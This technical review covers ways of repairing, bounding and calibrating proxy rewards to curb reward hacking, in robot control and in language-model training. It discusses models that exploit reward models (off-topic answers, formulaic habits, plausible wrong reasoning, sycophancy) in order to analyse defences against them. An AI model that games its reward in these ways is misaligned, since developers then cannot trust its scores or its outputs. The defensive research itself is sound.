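The grid is also the only problem in which this test would be informative. In insulin dosing, the hacked policy and the reference policy differ by about 91 points of true reward per step, according to Laidlaw and colleagues' figures. If the labels use the same units, the difference from a single step is enough to make the right answer certain, even at T = 2. Even the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward differ by about 5 points per step, which adds up to hundreds over a trajectory. So the simulated experts almost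 never make a mistake, whereas real doctors comparing weeks of glucose readings surely would. Flipping a fixed share of the labels, as Cao and colleagues did with their robot arm, would be a better test.

### Proxies that are too pessimistic

The loss in reward repair suits a proxy that is too optimistic, one that never gives a step less than the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails.

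Reward repair was tested on proxies that undervalue good behaviour. In the tomato grid, a modified proxy penalised three of the nine tomatoes. Reward repair still came close to the best possible return but needed more comparisons. In traffic, the proxy was the true reward without its speed term, so it undervalued smooth traffic. One round of 361 comparisons was enough to repair it. The original insulin proxy is also too pessimistic in places, because good treatment costs money.

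In the lockdown test, the proxy is the true reward with the penalty for critical cases made 20 times lower. If that means a smaller penalty, the proxy gives too much reward wherever people are critically ill and the right amount everywhere else, which makes it optimistic by the paper's definition. Reward repair did well on this test and needed fewer labels than learning from scratch, but the result isn't evidence about pessimism.

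These altered proxies also include most of what the designer wants. The lockdown and traffic proxies each differ from the true reward by one term, which is about the easiest case for a method that learns only what is missing.

### Why one random proxy worked and another didn't

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato grid's proxy with a neural network that had random weights, reward repair didn't get close to the best return. They conclude that learning from scratch is probably better when there is no informative proxy. However, Cao and colleagues report that their method remained robust with a purely random proxy on a robot arm.

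The two proxies are random in different ways. A network with random weights is a fixed function, so the same square of the grid always has the highest reward, and an agent can walk there and stay, as it does with the sprinkler. Cao and colleagues describe their proxy as "a random value with the same scale as the residual reward". If that means a new random number at every step, no state reliably gives more reward than another, so the noise slows learning but gives the agent nothing to exploit.

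Their correction can also cancel a random proxy more easily, because it takes the proxy's value as an input and can learn to subtract it. The bound doesn't prevent this, since the proxy's value is on the same scale as the correction. Reward repair has to learn the random network's function from comparisons of whole trajectories. Its loss makes that harder, because a random reward ranks some pairs correctly by chance, and the loss discourages any change to the rewards in those pairs.

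The tasks differ as well. With a useless proxy, either method can at best learn the reward from scratch. That works on the robot arm given enough labels, but in the tomato grid even the dedicated from-scratch learner kept failing. So the results don't contradict each other, but no one has shown which of these differences matters most. Swapping the two kinds of random proxy between the experiments would be an easy way to find out.

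### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward repair ends with a policy at least as good as the reference policy. Suppose the best policy for the corrected reward is the same in two successive rounds, and call it π. Then

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The proof assumes the following:

- People judge trajectories by regret, which here means how much return the agent's actions gave up compared with the best possible actions, and they never make a mistake.
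- In each round, people compare every trajectory that the agent's policy could produce with every trajectory that the reference policy could produce.
- The corrected reward agrees with every label collected so far.
- Training finds the best policy for the corrected reward.
- The two penalties in the loss fade to nothing over time, and the method always compares the agent with the reference policy.

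Because π was also the best policy in the previous round, people have already compared all its trajectories with the reference policy's. Since π is optimal for the corrected reward, its trajectories have zero regret under that reward, so none of them is worse under it than any trajectory of the reference policy. The corrected reward agrees with people's choices, and those choices reflect true regret. Therefore no trajectory of π has more true regret than any trajectory of the reference policy, and π's average true regret is no higher than the reference policy's.

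The corrected reward is therefore no longer hackable under Laidlaw et al.'s definition, with this reference policy as the threshold. It is also unhackable under Skalse et al.'s definition, but only relative to the set containing just π and the reference policy.

The experiments don't meet these conditions. The simulated people judge by summed reward with some randomness, each round samples between 19 and 79 trajectories per policy, and neither the fit nor the training is perfect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the assumption about regret is strong for whole trajectories. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

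Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the agent will do at least as well as the reference policy. In the tomato grid, this allows an agent that waters three of nine tomatoes. In the lockdown problem, it allows a true return of −12.3 when −2.7 is achievable. A designer could get the same minimum without any labels by running the reference policy.

The theorem's guarantee is strongest when the reference policy acts at random. A policy that takes every action with some probability will occasionally act perfectly from start to finish, so one of its possible trajectories has zero regret. Since no trajectory of π can have more regret than that, π must be optimal. But the proof requires people to compare every possible trajectory, and the tomato grid has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of actions. A sample of 19 will almost certainly not include a perfect one, so the theorem doesn't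 explain the good results with a randomly initialised reference policy.

### How fair the comparison is

The evidence on the bounded correction is the weakest, because the baseline differs from the method that worked on robots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the main difference is that their baseline uses PPO instead of soft actor-critic. It also compares whole trajectories instead of 50-step segments, and its correction takes the state, the action and the next state as inputs but not the proxy's value.

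The scale of the proxy may matter even more. Cao and colleagues normalise the proxy before adding a correction between −1 and 1, but the baseline's description mentions the tanh and no normalisation. If the insulin proxy varies by tens of points per step, a correction capped at 1 could hardly repair it, whatever comparisons people made. The baseline's poor results would then show only that a bound must match the proxy's scale.

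It is also slightly unclear which attempts this baseline compares. According to one passage, it differs from the from-scratch learner only in the reward, so it could compare the agent's attempts with the reference policy's. But the explanation of its failure in the tomato grid mentions only the agent's own attempts. If the reference policy's attempts were available and the method still failed, the cause would be its loss or how it chose pairs.

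The tuning may have slightly favored reward repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the learning rates and network sizes by fitting comparisons in which one trajectory always came from the reference policy, as in the comparisons that reward repair collects. The other trajectory sometimes came from a policy trained on the true reward, which no designer would have in practice. Every method that learns a reward benefited from this, so all the absolute results are somewhat optimistic.

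Still, these details probably don't explain the whole lead. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the bounded correction their own loss, it still needed more labels than reward repair in every problem except traffic. Reward repair without that loss became unstable. Both the comparisons with the reference policy and the loss seem to matter.

Comparing reward repair with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the bound. Only the baseline has a hard bound, and the two methods differ in many other ways. The main experiments of Cao and colleagues don't vary the bound either. A direct test would normalise the proxies and run reward repair with and without a tanh, changing nothing else. The bound might help by keeping a few bad labels from creating a huge new reward to exploit. It wouldn't stop the agent from staying on one tomato, because a capped reward of 1 per step still adds up to about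 95. It could also make the sprinkler harder to fix, since the agent can collect that mistaken reward at every step.

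## Corrections and bounds on rewards for language models

Training usually gives a language model a single score for a whole response, rather than a small reward at every step as in the tomato grid. The prompt acts as the state and the response as one action, so a correction between −c and c can change a response's total reward by at most c.

The base reward also differs. For open-ended requests, it is usually a reward model that developers have already fitted to people's choices between responses. For mathematics and code, it is often an automatic check that gives 1 if the final answer matches or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A reward model can score any response, but training can exploit its errors. Automatic checks are harder to exploit but don't distinguish a nearly correct answer from nonsense, since both get 0.

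### Squashing the whole reward

Training on an unbounded reward-model score can ruin a language model's answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small model trained with PPO. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

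Their remedy compares each response with M reference responses to the same prompt, which come from the model as it was before PPO. If r is the reward model's score for the new response and the other scores belong to the reference responses, the training reward is

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to a reference response. It always lies between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues use ten reference responses per prompt, but one works about as well.

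In their main experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model on about 33,000 examples and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the results. The win rate in the table is how often the judge chose the trained model's response over the starting model's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores responses from 0 to 10. Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

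| Reward used in PPO | Limits | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting model) | – | 50.00 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | None | 0.10 | 1.93 |
| Score minus μ, divided by s | None | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to μ ± s | Move with the mean | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Log of a sigmoid | At most 0, no minimum | 47.56 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 66.98 | 4.88 |
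| Sigmoid of the centred score | 0 to 1 | 70.81 | 5.06 |

Clipping limits the reward at every moment, but it failed because the limits follow the running mean. They rise as the model's scores rise, so the scores can keep increasing. The model's responses became more than three times as long as the starting model's. A bound on the reward has to stay fixed relative to something that training doesn't change, such as the reference responses.

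The win rate slightly favours the sigmoid, because that method trains for predicted wins against the starting model. But the sigmoid also ranks first on MT-Bench, which doesn't compare responses with the starting model's.

The result also depends on when training stops. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint (the best version of the model saved during training). A developer who stopped unshaped training at the right moment would lose much less than the table suggests. Squashing the reward gives the developer a longer period in which to stop. When training continued for a second pass through the data, the win rate with the sigmoid stayed high, while the win rate with the reward rescaled by its minimum and maximum fell.

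### What squashing changes

The sigmoid always increases, so it never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, at least with one reference response. It can still change which policy has the highest average. Suppose one model scores 1 above the reference on both coding questions and poems. A second model scores 1 below the reference on coding questions and 4 above it on poems. With equal numbers of each, the averages are:

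| Model | Coding | Poems | Average score | Average after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Uneven | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

Training on the raw score favours the uneven model, and training on the squashed score favours the even one. The best response to each prompt is the same under both rewards, so the choice of reward wouldn't matter if a model could choose each response separately. But a language model answers every prompt with the same weights, so improving on one kind of prompt can make it worse on another. Squashing makes very high scores on some prompts count for less against lower scores on others.

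This is often what a developer wants, because the reward model is easiest to exploit at very high scores. But it can also discard real quality. If the poems really were better by 4, the uneven model might be more useful.

Squashing shrinks an exploit's advantage over an honest response but doesn't reverse it. If an honest response scores 3 above the reference and an exploit scores 10 above it, the squashed rewards are 0.953 and 0.99995. The exploit still scores higher, but by 0.047 instead of 7, so training pushes the model toward it much less strongly.

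Some training algorithms restore most of that incentive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of five responses are the honest one above and the fifth is the exploit. After the division, the exploit has an advantage of about 2, whether its reward exceeds the honest response's by 7 or by 0.047.

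This may be one reason why squashing helped less under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward and to about 0.62 with the squashed one. With Qwen3 4B, the unshaped reward ended slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, because they think much of the benefit comes from giving the critic less extreme rewards to predict.

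They support that explanation with a theorem that bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)². At their discount factor of 0.999, the bound is a million, which is far too loose to support the explanation. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The squashed reward arrives only once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The reward also includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which adds some variance.

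### Adding a capped term to a correctness check

When a check can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a designer can keep it as the main reward and add a small learned term for qualities it does not measure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a learned style term adds between −0.3 and 0.3. A correct answer then earns at least 0.7 and a wrong answer at most 0.3, so no wrong answer can outscore a correct one.

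If the cap rises to 0.6, the worst-written correct answer earns 0.4 and the best-written wrong one earns 0.6. With a cap of c, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one if 1 − c is larger than c, which means c must be below 0.5. If the style term can only add reward, from 0 to c, any cap below 1 works.

Even a safe cap doesn't guarantee that the most accurate model gets the highest average reward. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly with an average style score of −0.1 earns 0.8, while one that answers 80% correctly with a perfect style score of 0.3 earns 1.1. Training could lower accuracy to improve style if, for example, the model shortened its reasoning to make its answers read better. This tradeoff could reduce accuracy by at most 2c, which is 60 percentage points with c = 0.3 and 10 points with c = 0.05.

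Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use this kind of cap to combine a mathematics check with a reward model. They sample a group of responses to each problem and split them into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each part, they rescale the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score u. The reward is then

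$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails the check} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the answer passes} \end{cases}$$

The two ranges stay apart as long as α + β is below 1. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for harder ones, which keeps the sum far below 1. They also weight the reward more heavily on problems where the reward model's scores vary widely.

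They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 easily checked problems. The table shows accuracy in percent on four benchmarks with checkable answers and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers come in forms that automatic checks often grade incorrectly.

| Training reward | Checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
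| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Capped reward-model term | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Capped term with problem weights | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A plain weighted sum of the check and the reward model did barely better than the check alone. Most of the gain on both sets of problems came from the cap. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

The capped term helps most when every response in a group gets the same result from the check. The check alone then gives the model nothing to learn from, because no response scores above the group's average. In a separate test, grading only the wrong answers raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 62.2% to 68.4%. But the cap protects least when every answer in a group is wrong. With no correct answer in the group, training favours the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest. If the algorithm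 divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of the cap makes no difference in such a group.

The reward model needs some limit. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems using only the reward model's score, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150. Their main results list this kind of training at 79.6% on the same benchmark, which must come from a checkpoint before the collapse. As with squashing, the gap between methods therefore depends on when training stops.

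A tight cap also limits how much the reward model can correct the check's mistakes. On HardVerify-Math, the best check that Tao and colleagues tested accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the correct ones, usually because of their format. With α = 0.05, a correct answer that the check rejects can receive a reward of at most 0.05, however highly the reward model scores it. This may be why the best cap was about 0.05 on easily checked problems but 0.1 or 0.2 on a mixture that included harder ones.

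Another way to keep the learned term from outweighing the check is to count the term only when the answer passes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code, among those that reward both the outcome and the process. Posterior-GRPO counts its reward for reasoning only when the program works. If the learned term is never negative, correct answers score higher than wrong ones even without a cap, but the term doesn't help the model with problems it always gets wrong.

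### Rewards for each step of the reasoning

A process reward model scores every line of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, so small rewards can again add up. A cap of 0.3 per line allows a total of 3 over ten lines, which is three times the reward for a correct answer.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this problem. Models trained on process rewards wrote nonsense or added unnecessary steps to their solutions. The paper proposed two remedies, Clip, which stops the model from exploiting the reward model's scores, and Delta, which keeps the total reward bounded.

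Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose a stricter fix. If F_t is the score for line t, they replace it with

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

where F̄ is the average score over all lines of the same response. The new scores add up to zero, so the total for any response is exactly what the check gives it. The limit comes from this centring, with no cap on the individual scores. Like the potential-based terms described earlier, the added rewards can't change which response is best.

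For example, suppose each good line earns 1 and each bad line earns −1. A correct answer with four good lines earns 1 + 4 = 5. A wrong answer with ten good lines and two bad ones earns more, 0 + 8 = 8. After centring, each good line in the wrong answer earns 0.33 and each bad one −1.67, so its line rewards sum to zero. The correct answer's line rewards also sum to zero, so the correct answer earns 1 in total and the wrong one 0.

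Forbes and colleagues tested this on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line labeled good or bad. They recalculated each solution's total reward and found the highest-scoring solutions to each question. The table shows the percentage of all solutions in each category.

| Process reward | Correct, top score | Correct, lower score | Wrong, top score | Wrong, lower score |
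|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Centred | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With the original reward, about 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6). The 44.8% of solutions that were correct but not top-scoring are a less serious problem, because many of them probably scored below another correct solution with more good lines, which doesn't reduce accuracy.

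The table probably exaggerates the danger from wrong solutions at the top, where Delta looks worst. If a wrong solution ranks above all the correct ones, those correct solutions count as correct but lower, and only 0.6% of solutions were in that group. Most of the 13.5% that were wrong and at the top therefore probably belong to questions that no recorded solution answered correctly. Rewarding them still teaches a model to write plausible wrong answers, but it doesn't favour those answers over right ones.

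The perfect result for centring follows from the arithmetic, because every solution's total equals its score on the check. Forbes and colleagues trained no model, so the test shows that the original reward creates an incentive to write wrong answers, but not how often a model would do so. It also doesn't show that centred rewards help a model learn.

Centring also removes useful information. A wrong solution with twelve good lines and a wrong solution with twelve bad lines both get zero on every line. Centred process rewards have no effect if the algorithm gives every line the same credit based on the response's total reward, so they can help only an algorithm that credits lines separately.

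Forbes and colleagues' second method adapts the action-dependent reward shaping mentioned earlier and keeps more of the original scores. It lowers a wrong solution's process reward only as far as needed to keep its total below that of the best correct one, and raises correct solutions so that none falls behind. It produced the same percentages as centring. The method requires the best correct solution's score, which isn't available for a question that the model has never solved.

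### Subtracting an estimated bias

When no check exists, a designer can try to remove a known fault from the reward model. The best-known fault is rewarding responses for being long. The early remedy subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each character, but reward models use different scales, so an amount that works for one can be too much or too little for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated the amount from the reward model's own scores. They assumed that the score is the sum of a true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

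$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\text{length of } x)$$

They estimated b by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many responses as a function of length, then subtracted the curve from each score. Suppose responses of 500 characters score 2 on average and responses of 2,000 characters score 3. A 500-character response that scores 2.6 is 0.6 above the average for its length, while a 2,000-character response that scores 3.4 is only 0.4 above. The correction therefore ranks the shorter response higher.

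Combined with a fixed length penalty, this correction raised the average score of 33 reward models on the benchmark RewardBench by 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for two language models, whose length-adjusted win rates rose by about 9.5 and 7 points. The correction needs no new labels, but it assumes that long responses are no better on average than short ones. If longer responses are more helpful, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve makes the reward worse.

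Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid that assumption by comparing responses that differ in length but not in correctness. They asked a language model to make correct answers to school mathematics problems wordier, from about 171 words to 477. A reward model turns each response into a vector of numbers, h, before it calculates the score. Fein and colleagues subtract the average vector of the short versions from that of the long versions and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every response's vector:

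$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the corrected vector contains nothing along p. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If w holds the weights, the corrected score is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

This correction is additive, like the others in this line of work, but it is not fitted to preferences. The factor p · h measures how wordy the response is, and w · p measures how much the reward model's score rises with wordiness. If w · p is 0.5, a response with p · h = 4 loses 2 points and one with p · h = 1 loses 0.5.

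If the reward model penalizes wordiness, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long responses. Fein and colleagues found this bias in several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length seen in older models. The recent models now sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues tested the correction by having five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Among answers to the same problem, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had caused few of the wrong choices. On open-ended prompts, the correction improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models and did better than Huang and colleagues' method. One likely reason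 is that their curve mixes responses to all prompts, while reward models always choose between responses to the same prompt.

Removing a direction could also remove something useful. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The observed loss of 0.8 points is better evidence that the harm is small.

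The same method reduced the reward models' preference for answers in certain positions in a list and their dislike of hedged answers. It failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced sycophancy, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other losses.

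A single direction can't solve this problem because agreeing with the user is good in some responses and bad in others. The correction would have to depend on both whether the response agrees and whether the user is right. A neural network fitted to people's choices could learn this if the comparisons included users who were right and users who were wrong.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on a corrected reward. Picking the best of 64 answers optimizes a reward much less than thousands of training steps do. Once longer answers no longer get higher rewards, a model in training might learn to produce other features that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

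### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new exploits while the model trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then write one new penalty, and a smaller model checks every response for all the current penalties. The reward becomes

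$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r_RM is the reward model's score, and h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 if not. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. They drop a penalty when no response in a sample triggers it.

They tested this on replies to counselling patients and on short stories. The table compares the trained models' scores on outside benchmarks, where higher is better. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

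| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | End | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the models scored higher on the reward model and lower on the benchmarks, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Unlike squashing, the penalties also clearly improved the best checkpoint, so their benefit didn't depend only on when training stopped.

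In counselling, about half of the final gain came from one of the benchmark's five categories, which covers communication problems specific to AI. Clinical accuracy improved by only 0.19. The penalties therefore seem to have removed irritating habits more than they improved the clinical content.

These corrections are substantial. At the end of training without penalties, the average counselling reply showed more than four of the habits. Under the corrected reward, it would lose more than 2 points, twice the average score that the reward model gave it.

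The penalties also work only while some responses to a prompt still avoid the penalized habit, so they have to be added before the habit becomes universal. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of 16 responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. If all 16 begin with "Okay", each reward and the average fall by 0.5, so the penalty has no effect. The sprinkler's reward cancelled in the same way when both attempts in a comparison ended at the sprinkler.

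The method resembles the reward repair of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but it can't raise the reward for good responses that the reward model undervalues. It also uses a language model, instead of comparisons, to determine what counts as a bad habit.

Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues fit their correction to new preferences. That would require freezing an existing reward model, collecting comparisons of the responses it overrates, and fitting only an added term, as Cao and colleagues did for robots. The closest test retrained the whole reward model on the habits the penalties had uncovered. Training a language model with the new reward model still led to reward hacking, and adding penalties to the new reward model still improved the results.

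## Calibration of a corrected reward

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. If it gives one behaviour an 80% chance of winning a comparison, people should choose that behaviour in about 80% of such comparisons. A corrected reward can train a good policy without being calibrated. But the probabilities need to be right if a designer also uses them to pick informative comparisons or to decide which cases a person should check.

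### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration requires labelled comparisons that the designer did not use to fit the reward. For each comparison, the designer records the probability that the model gives to the behaviour it predicts will be preferred, then groups the comparisons by that probability. The table shows made-up results for 400 comparisons.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction (%) | How often people agreed (%) | Gap (points) |
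|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 60–70% | 80 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 70–80% | 60 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 97 | 80 | 17 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100 \times 1 + 80 \times 5 + 60 \times 10 + 60 \times 15 + 100 \times 17}{400} = 9.25 \text{ points}$$

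In every group, people agreed with this model less often than it predicted, so it is overconfident. Some of the error could be due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3 points with groups of this size.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts every pair in both orders, so a prediction of 80% for A over B also counts as 20% for B over A. This doesn't change the ECE if the groups are symmetric around 50%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the calculation to rankings of several items.

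A low ECE doesn't make a reward useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, for process reward models, that a model can get an ECE of zero by always predicting the average. For preferences, a reward that scores every behaviour equally predicts 50% for every pair. If each pair is counted in both orders, the first behaviour is chosen exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score can distinguish such a reward from an informative one. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if people chose the behaviour and 0 if they didn't, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The model in the table scores about 0.23, so it is slightly more informative than that, despite its overconfidence.

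The designer also has to hold out whole trajectories rather than random pairs. Batches like those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reuse every trajectory many times, so nearly all the trajectories in randomly held-out pairs would also appear in the training pairs, and the reward would look better calibrated than it is.

### Why accuracy and returns don't reveal it

The model in the table ranks 263 of the 400 pairs as people did, an accuracy of 66%, while its average confidence is 75%. Multiplying every margin by 0.45 would cut its ECE to about 2.4 points. The accuracy would stay at 66%, because the same behaviour would still score higher in every pair. The best policy for the reward would also stay the same, and so would its true return.

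Accuracy and calibration can still improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for three 32-billion-parameter models on the RewardBench benchmark. The baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. Two versions of the paper's method reached 81.0% accuracy with an ECE of 10.6%, and 90.9% with an ECE of 5.2%. The ECE here is for predictions of whether a response is bad, normal or good, rather than which of two responses people prefer, so it isn't directly comparable with the calculation above.

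Neither of the two main papers on learned corrections reports calibration. Cao and colleagues report success rates, returns and, for the negated proxy, ranking accuracy. Their labels are usually error-free, so calibration on them would reflect only the model's ranking mistakes, not disagreement between people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report true returns. Their simulated labels would also allow an unusually direct test of calibration, because the simulator computes the exact probability of each choice. They could compare that probability with the corrected reward's prediction for each pair, without grouping the pairs. The tomato grid would be the best environment for this test, since the simulated insulin labels are almost never uncertain.

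### The proxy's units

A proxy reward is in whatever units its designer used. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the difference between two proxy rewards as log-odds, so the units determine how confident the starting prediction is.

Cao and colleagues use distances as their robot-arm proxies. Suppose the gripper stays 0.01 closer to the object throughout one 50-step segment than throughout another. The proxy's margin is 0.5, which gives a predicted 62% chance that people choose the closer segment. If the distance were in metres and the designer switched to centimetres without normalising, the margin would be 50 and the predicted chance would be nearly 100%, even though neither the people nor the robot had changed.

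Normalisation removes this dependence on units, but it can't tell the model how consistent people are, because it doesn't use the labels at all.

The missing quantity is a multiplier k on the proxy:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = k\,\big(R_{\text{proxy}}(A) - R_{\text{proxy}}(B)\big) + g(A) - g(B)$$

where g(A) is the correction's total for behaviour A. Suppose that when the proxy's margin is 0.2, people agree with the proxy 90% of the time. The log-odds of 90% are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so k has to be 2.2/0.2, which is about 11. Without the multiplier, the proxy would predict only 55%. The control-task reward models of Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, include a similar number, but it multiplies the whole return rather than just a proxy.

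A designer can fit the multiplier before the correction:

1. Collect some comparisons and set the correction to zero.
2. Choose the k that minimises the cross-entropy loss. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept.
3. Freeze k and fit the correction with the multiplied proxy in the sum.
4. Check the result on held-out comparisons.

Step 2 needs few labels because it estimates only one number, k. With 100 comparisons like those in the example, the standard error of k would be about 1.7.

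Leaving out the multiplier wastes part of the correction on rescaling the proxy. If k should be 11 and the designer leaves it at 1, the loss pushes the correction to add ten times the proxy before it can fix any errors. Cao and colleagues' correction could learn this easily, since it takes the proxy's value as an input. But it is limited to between -1 and 1, so it can add ten times the proxy only if the proxy's values span no more than 0.2.

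The comparisons in step 1 should show ordinary behaviour, not exploits. Suppose 80 pairs have a proxy margin of 0.2 and people agree with the proxy on 72 of them. In another 20 pairs, the proxy favours an exploit by 2 and people always reject it. The best single multiplier for all 100 pairs is about −0.8, which would reverse the proxy's ranking even on the ordinary pairs, where it is mostly right. Fitting the multiplier to only the 80 ordinary pairs gives 11 and leaves the correction to handle the exploit. Comparisons among a reference policy's own trajectories would be a natural source of ordinary pairs.

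These results, and the effects of bounds, penalties and reward scale described below, follow from the Bradley-Terry formula. No published experiment with a learned correction seems to have tested them.

### How a bound limits confidence

When each response gets a single score, as in most language-model training, a bound on the correction directly limits the predicted probability. With a bound of c, the correction can raise one response by at most c and lower the other by at most c, so it can shift the margin by 2c. If the proxy favours the wrong response by m, the highest probability that the corrected reward can give to the right one is

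$$P_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2c - m)}}$$

If the proxy ties the two responses and c is 1, the maximum is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The corrected reward can't express a stronger preference, however many people agree. To predict that people choose a response with probability p, the bound has to be at least

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + m\right)$$

| How often people choose the response | Proxy ties | Proxy favours the other by 1 | Proxy favours the other by 3 |
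|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 2.80 | 3.80 |

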